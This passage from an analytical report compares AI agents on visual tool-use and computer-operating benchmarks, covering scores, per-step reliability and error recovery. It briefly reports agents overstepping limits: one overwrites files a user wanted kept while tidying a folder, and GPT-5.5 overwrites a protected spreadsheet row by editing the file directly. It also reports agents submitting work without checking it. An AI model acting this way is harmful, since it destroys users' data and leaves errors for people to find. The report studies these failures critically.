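| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 28 |
| Image processing only | 42 | 36 |
| Search only | 55 | 28 |
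| All | 57 | 37 |

Gemini's gain came almost entirely from search, and Claude's from image processing. Su and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's stronger perception, which lets it extract reliable clues for a search without help. That is plausible, but image processing helped Claude solve only eight more tasks, and much of that gain could be due to chance.

Tools should help on AgentVista, because Su and colleagues designed every task to need at least two types of tool and removed tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. Even so, the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved only 27.3% of the tasks with every tool available. Expert annotators take about half an hour per task, but Su and colleagues don't report how often they succeed.

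Agents also give inconsistent results across attempts at the same task. Gemini 3 Flash solved 21.1% of AgentVista tasks on a single attempt and 51.7% at least once in 16 attempts. When the same model picked the best of its 16 answers, it reached 30.6%, so it often failed to pick a correct answer it had produced.

On VisualToolBench, GPT-5's performance dropped by 11% to 14% without tools, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%. Scale Labs doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro also benefited little from tools on VTC-Bench, where it lost two points when writing code and gained less than two with ready-made tools. The newer Gemini 3 Pro gained more than six points from tools on both VTC-Bench and AgentVista, so this weakness may be limited to the older model. *VRIQ*, another test of visual reasoning, found only modest gains from tools.

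### Scores that compare different models

Rankings of agents show which systems perform best, but they can't show how much tools contribute, because the models differ too. On VisualToolBench, the best score in October 2025 was 18.68%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The current leaderboard has since added several newer models:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% |
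| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 18.7% |

The best score has more than doubled, but this may reflect newer models' ability to perceive images better rather than better tool use. Scale Labs attributes 70% to 82% of the original models' failures to perception. The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the improvement because the test, like OWLViz, includes only tasks that leading models had failed (in this case, at least two of three models).

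More tool calls did not mean better results. OpenAI's o3 made about 13 calls per task, while GPT-5 made fewer than nine and scored higher. Human-written reference solutions typically needed fewer than five calls.

Agent-X does not compare models with and without tools, and it lists no human score beside its main results. Ashraf and colleagues report that every model had less than 50% "full-chain success", but they base this on the accuracy of final answers, so a model could succeed despite some faulty steps. The best model, o4-mini, scored 45%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40% and GPT-4o at 37%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

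VIALS-AA has more recent results, but every model in it has tools, and Artificial Analysis compares the models only with one another, not with people. On its strict measure, which requires all three attempts at a task to be correct, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in November 2026, just behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 64%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored only 45% on the strict measure.

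Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% versus 59%). Extra calls can also be expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% but cost about thirty times as much per task as Sol, which cost $0.06.

In one VIALS-AA task, two agents reached the same answer with very different amounts of work. The picture shows a gel in which proteins appear as spots, with heavier proteins higher up. The model has to find spot 22 and estimate its weight from a scale at the side. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons. Astra enlarged the picture four times, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns. Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to measure the scale and calculate the weight, and also got it right.

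Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 images, but gave the wrong answer, 50–70 kilodaltons. It had apparently measured the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot they mark. Sonnet measured the label as level with 53 kilodaltons and the spot as level with 48.7, a difference of 13 pixels. Grok's grids and guide lines could make its measurement more precise but not correct its choice of what to measure.

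## How far agents that operate a screen narrow the gap to humans

GUI agents usually have to change something on a computer, such as a document or a booking, rather than answer a question about a picture. Those tested in OWLViz took only one or two actions per task and did worse than GPT-4o alone. Much newer agents have passed the human score on a well-known test of short computer tasks. But in June 2026 the best agent completed only about a fifth of a set of workflows that take people a median of 1.6 hours.

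### One task, step by step

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must right-align the text on slide 3, centre it on slide 4 and left-align it on slide 5. The table shows the agent's work on slide 3. The ways of avoiding vision are illustrations.

| Step | What the agent does | Can it do this without vision? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the screen | Notices which slide is open and whether any text is selected | Partly, if the harness supplies a text description of the controls |
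| Choose an action | Decides to select the text before aligning it | Yes, if it knows the state of the screen and how the program works |
| Locate the target | Finds the text box, then the alignment button | Yes, by using the Tab key and a keyboard shortcut |
| Act | Drags across the text and clicks the button | Yes, because the harness carries out the action |
| Check the result | Sees whether the text has moved | Partly, by reading the alignment setting in the saved file |

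Developers call the text description an accessibility tree, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld* lists it as one form of input for agents. An agent could also skip most of the loop by running a script that changes all three slides in the file. The script wouldn't show whether the right-aligned text now covers a picture, so a careful agent would still look at the slides afterwards.

In the run that Bang and colleagues describe, the agent clicked the button it intended to but chose the wrong action. The mouse pointer was already over an alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) points out that grounding single operations isn't enough, because the operations must together produce the result the user wants.

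### Passing the human score on OSWorld

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* contains 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications. One script prepares the computer for each task, and another checks the resulting files and settings. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents need about 30 steps on average. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model at the test's release in 2024 completed 12.24%.

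By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) by XLANG Lab and collaborators. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) puts the best agents above 85% in July. According to the news report *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026), an agent first beat the human score in December 2025, when Simular's Agent S reached 72.6%, a lead of about one task.

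Opus 4.8 leads people by about 11 points, with a standard error of about three, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the human score comes from an earlier version of the test than Opus 4.8's. It predates the July 2025 revision, which corrected tasks, updated applications and made the scoring more robust, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

One task is to join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with their header rows. XLANG Lab decided to give full points for any valid way of joining them. The original scripts may have rejected some of people's valid solutions, so people might score higher on the revised version. Measuring the difference would require a new human test on the revised tasks.

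OSWorld also checks only the final state, not how the agent reached it. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a folder but overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A script that checks only whether the folder is tidy would pass it. The score doesn't reflect time or cost either, so a higher success rate doesn't show that an agent is the better choice for a task.

### Workflows that take hours

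OSWorld 2.0 replaces short tasks with 108 long workflows. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts with emails and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it has to claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask a simulated user about.

The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the original test. Claude Opus 4.7, limited to one tool call per step, made 318 calls per workflow, compared with about 30 before.

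Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that full completion requires every checkpoint to pass, while the partial score gives credit for the ones that do. These are the results at release, with up to 500 steps per workflow:

| Model and calls per step | Full completion | Partial score | Tool calls per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 |
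| Claude Opus 4.8, one | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| GPT-5.5, several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 |
| MiniMax M3, one | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 |

The best full-completion score has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the top few systems is uncertain. The gap to human performance is also unknown, because the paper reports how long people take but not how often they succeed. Two people worked through each workflow to check that it was solvable, and the team removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous, so a skilled person with enough time can presumably finish most of them.

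Success rates fell as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of those that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

Even among workflows that people can finish in under 30 minutes, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that the average partial score across five models was below 30%. Only 11% were easy, with an average above 70%. These percentages match 4/9 and 1/9 after rounding, so the group may contain as few as nine workflows.

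Agents still trail humans partly because they see the screen only at intervals. In a travel-booking workflow, a pop-up advertisement moves continuously. A person closes it without trouble. The agent recognises the close button correctly but misses it, because it clicks where the button was in its last screenshot.

Other failures had little to do with vision. In a purchase-order workflow, a chat message changed the approval rules while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old rules. Agents also submitted an expense claim without checking every field, and lost details they had read hundreds of steps earlier. Perception and knowledge of specialised software mattered more in a design task, where agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

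The paper concludes that difficulty with basic clicking or coding does not explain most agent failures. Agents scored lowest on workflows where they had to infer unstated facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting records or respond to changes. Failures on these workflows are closer to the reasoning errors in EXPLORE-Bench than to the misreadings that caused most failures on image questions.

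### Full completion and partial credit

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score is not directly comparable with the 20.6% from June because the two use different metrics. OpenAI's figure is a partial score, and it covers only the workflows that run without internet access, in a newer release of the test.

The closest earlier figure is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, 18 points below Astra's. Some of that difference may come from the change of workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score was 62.6% at launch, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard *OSWorld 2.0*, and 65.7% in the table with Astra. If the change of workflows explains that three-point difference, the remaining improvement is still large, at about 15 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% in the same table, so Astra's lead over its nearest competitor was small.

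We can't convert a partial score into a completion rate. In the June results, four configurations had partial scores of about 49% but completed between 13.0% and 18.5% of the workflows. A partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 72.6%, and OpenAI gives no full-completion rate for Astra.

Confusing the two metrics can greatly exaggerate what agents can do alone. Cross reports a 73% "success rate" on OSWorld 2.0 for Sai, another agent from Simular, and infers that it could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help. But Cross compares this number with other models' partial scores, so it is probably a partial score too. An expense claim that passes 20 of its 27 checkpoints still needs a person to find and correct the other seven.

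*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets its agent run shell commands directly, as well as use the mouse and keyboard, whereas most official baselines use only screen actions. As with tools for image questions, a higher score may therefore reflect a better harness rather than a better model.

Agents may already be faster than people. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per workflow and Sol roughly 75, compared with a human median of about 96 minutes for the full set. However, the agents often left part of the work undone.

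### How reliable each step must be

The product formula for skills also works for steps, under the same assumptions. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of success is *r*ⁿ. For a 50% chance of success, each step needs a reliability of

*r* = 0.5^(1/*n*).

This gives a success rate per step of 97.7% for 30 steps and 99.8% for 318, so the failure rate must fall from about 1 in 44 steps to 1 in 459.

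An agent that completes 83.5% of 30-step tasks would get each step right 99.4% of the time. At the same rate, it would complete about 15% of 318-step tasks, close to the best scores on OSWorld 2.0. Longer tasks could therefore explain much of the fall between the two tests, even if no step became harder.

The close match is partly luck, though. In one setting, Opus 4.8 made 191 calls per workflow, for which the formula predicts a 32% success rate, but it scored 18.5%. In the other, it made 482 calls per workflow and scored 20.6%, compared with a predicted 6%. Tool calls are a poor unit for this calculation because an agent that checks its work makes more calls without necessarily adding chances to fail.

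The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and repairs a share *s* of its failures, its chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*))ⁿ.

With 99% reliability per step, repairs have a much larger effect on long tasks:

| Share of failures repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| 50% | 86% | 20% |
| 80% | 94% | 53% |
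| 90% | 97% | 73% |

An agent that repairs four out of five failures needs only 98.9% reliability per step, instead of 99.8%, to complete half of the 318-step tasks. This assumes that repairs cause no new errors and that mistakes can be undone. Some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, can't be.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

The agents in OSWorld 2.0 devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them, even though most of their workflows ended with something wrong. They evidently overlooked many errors, or noticed them and carried on.

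Bang and colleagues directly tested whether agents could recover from wrong actions. They took a run in which an agent had completed a task, returned to a point partway through, and had a model take wrong actions from there. The agent then had a few steps to restore the earlier state. To check whether it had, the researchers compared the screens and replayed the rest of the original actions. If the replay failed to complete the task, that could mean something not visible on the screen, such as a hidden setting, was still wrong.

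When the agents simply continued with the task, they rarely restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specially for computer use, did so in fewer than 1% of cases on average. Explicitly telling agents to go back, and showing them the state to restore, raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The largest gains were among general-purpose models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Bang and colleagues suspect that training specialised agents only on runs that move forward weakens their ability to go back.

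The first result probably understates how well agents cope with errors, because an agent passes the test only if it restores the original state. An agent that opens the wrong menu may reach its goal by another route without returning to the earlier screen, but it would still fail the test.

Bang and colleagues had EvoCUA retry tasks it had failed, starting from different points. Resuming one step before the first error worked better than starting over, especially when only one or two more attempts were available. But the experiment restored the earlier state perfectly, which agents often fail to do themselves.

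The gains were small when agents had to do the restoring themselves. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on OSWorld rose from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on how much history it received. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, which could easily be chance. EvoCUA fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B also fell slightly. A failed repair can leave the agent worse off, since it may act as if the repair had worked. In one run, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent tried to scroll through a font list that was no longer open.

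### Clicks, drags and dependent subgoals

A test that scores only the result can't show where a long task went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. A task counts as complete when a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marks every feasible subgoal as achieved. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals.

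Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, but five other models were within about three points, too close to rank them. Weaker models fell much further behind than on the original OSWorld. MiniMax M3 completed 28.9% of these tasks, compared with 75.2% of the original ones. The study has no human score for completing the tasks, so it doesn't show how far any of these models trail people.

The researchers also measured how often each type of action made progress towards a subgoal.

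| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

MiniMax M3 often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window. Its keyboard actions made progress twice as often as its clicks, so locating controls was probably a major weakness. The leading models have no such gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better with clicks than with the keyboard. Drags remain harder than clicks for most models, perhaps because a drag needs two accurate positions instead of one.

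An agent can click accurately on something irrelevant, so an action that makes no progress isn't necessarily a miss. Such actions also usually don't ruin the task, either because they are harmless or because the agent makes up for them later. About 10% of Opus 4.8's actions made no progress, and it took 67 steps per task. If every such action had made the task fail, and they occurred independently, it would have completed fewer than 0.1% of the tasks instead of 77.7%.

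Wasted steps take time even when an agent completes its task. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions in a task where it eventually achieved every subgoal. Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Opus 5 gave up on these after 9.5 steps on average, while Sonnet 5 kept trying for 39.8.

### Locating a control by its position

An instruction such as "click the button to the right of Save" requires the agent to find Save, understand the relation and place the pointer on the correct button. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests this skill separately from the rest of a task, using 994 instructions written in pairs. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same screenshot, but changing the relation, for example from left to right, moves the correct target from one candidate to the other.

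Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 19 models. On 185 instructions that human annotators had verified, it clicked inside the correct target 32.4% of the time, while people chose the correct target 96.9% of the time. This gap greatly exaggerates the difference in spatial understanding, because people chose between two candidates and would have scored 50% by guessing, while the models had to give coordinates anywhere on the screen, where a random click would almost always have missed.

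Most of the models' errors were clicks that landed outside both candidates. These made up 60% to 92% of clicks, depending on the type of relation. When models did hit one of the candidates, they chose the correct one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. They did little better than guessing when the relation was whether something was inside a panel or partly hidden, though these two relations appeared only in computer-drawn screenshots.

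Marking the two candidates on the screenshot made the models' task much more like the human one. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, about ten points below the human score. Opus 4.7's rose only from 31% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A score below chance is hard to explain by poor spatial understanding alone and may mean the model had trouble answering with marks.

On real screenshots, every model hit the target close to 0% of the time, partly because the targets were small. Jahin and Parvez also resized large screenshots, assuming that the lower of Claude's two size limits applied. Opus 4.7 accepts larger images, so it may have received less detail than it could have used.

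Newer models are much better at locating controls on at least one other test. ScreenSpot-Pro asks models to click on controls in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenAI reports these scores without tools:

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |

GUI-Primitives did not test any of these three models. Among ten of the models it did test, those that scored higher on GUI-Primitives also tended to score higher on ScreenSpot-Pro (rank correlation 0.74). Astra would therefore probably do much better than 32.4%. But ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't score spatial relations separately, so a high score on it doesn't show that this weakness has gone.

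### How agents finish tasks despite weak grounding

Agents often don't need precise spatial judgement. Many instructions name a control or a result instead of describing a position, and a model that can read the word "Save" doesn't need to work out what is beside it. A missed click also usually leaves the task possible to complete, and the agent can use the next screenshot to detect the miss and try again. GUI-Primitives allowed only one click, so models couldn't check the result and try again.

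Using the keyboard and the command line removes much of an agent's remaining need to aim clicks. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, clicks made up 27.4% of actions, while terminal commands and keyboard shortcuts together made up 38.7%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and 37% on operating the screen.

These methods help only when the information is available outside the picture. A script can find the largest number in a spreadsheet, but it can't easily judge whether an edited photograph looks right. Success on a computer task is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on the photographs in OWLViz or Humanity's Sixth Sense.

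Agents that avoid the screen can also make mistakes that a person using the program would be unlikely to make. In the purchase-order workflow, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.
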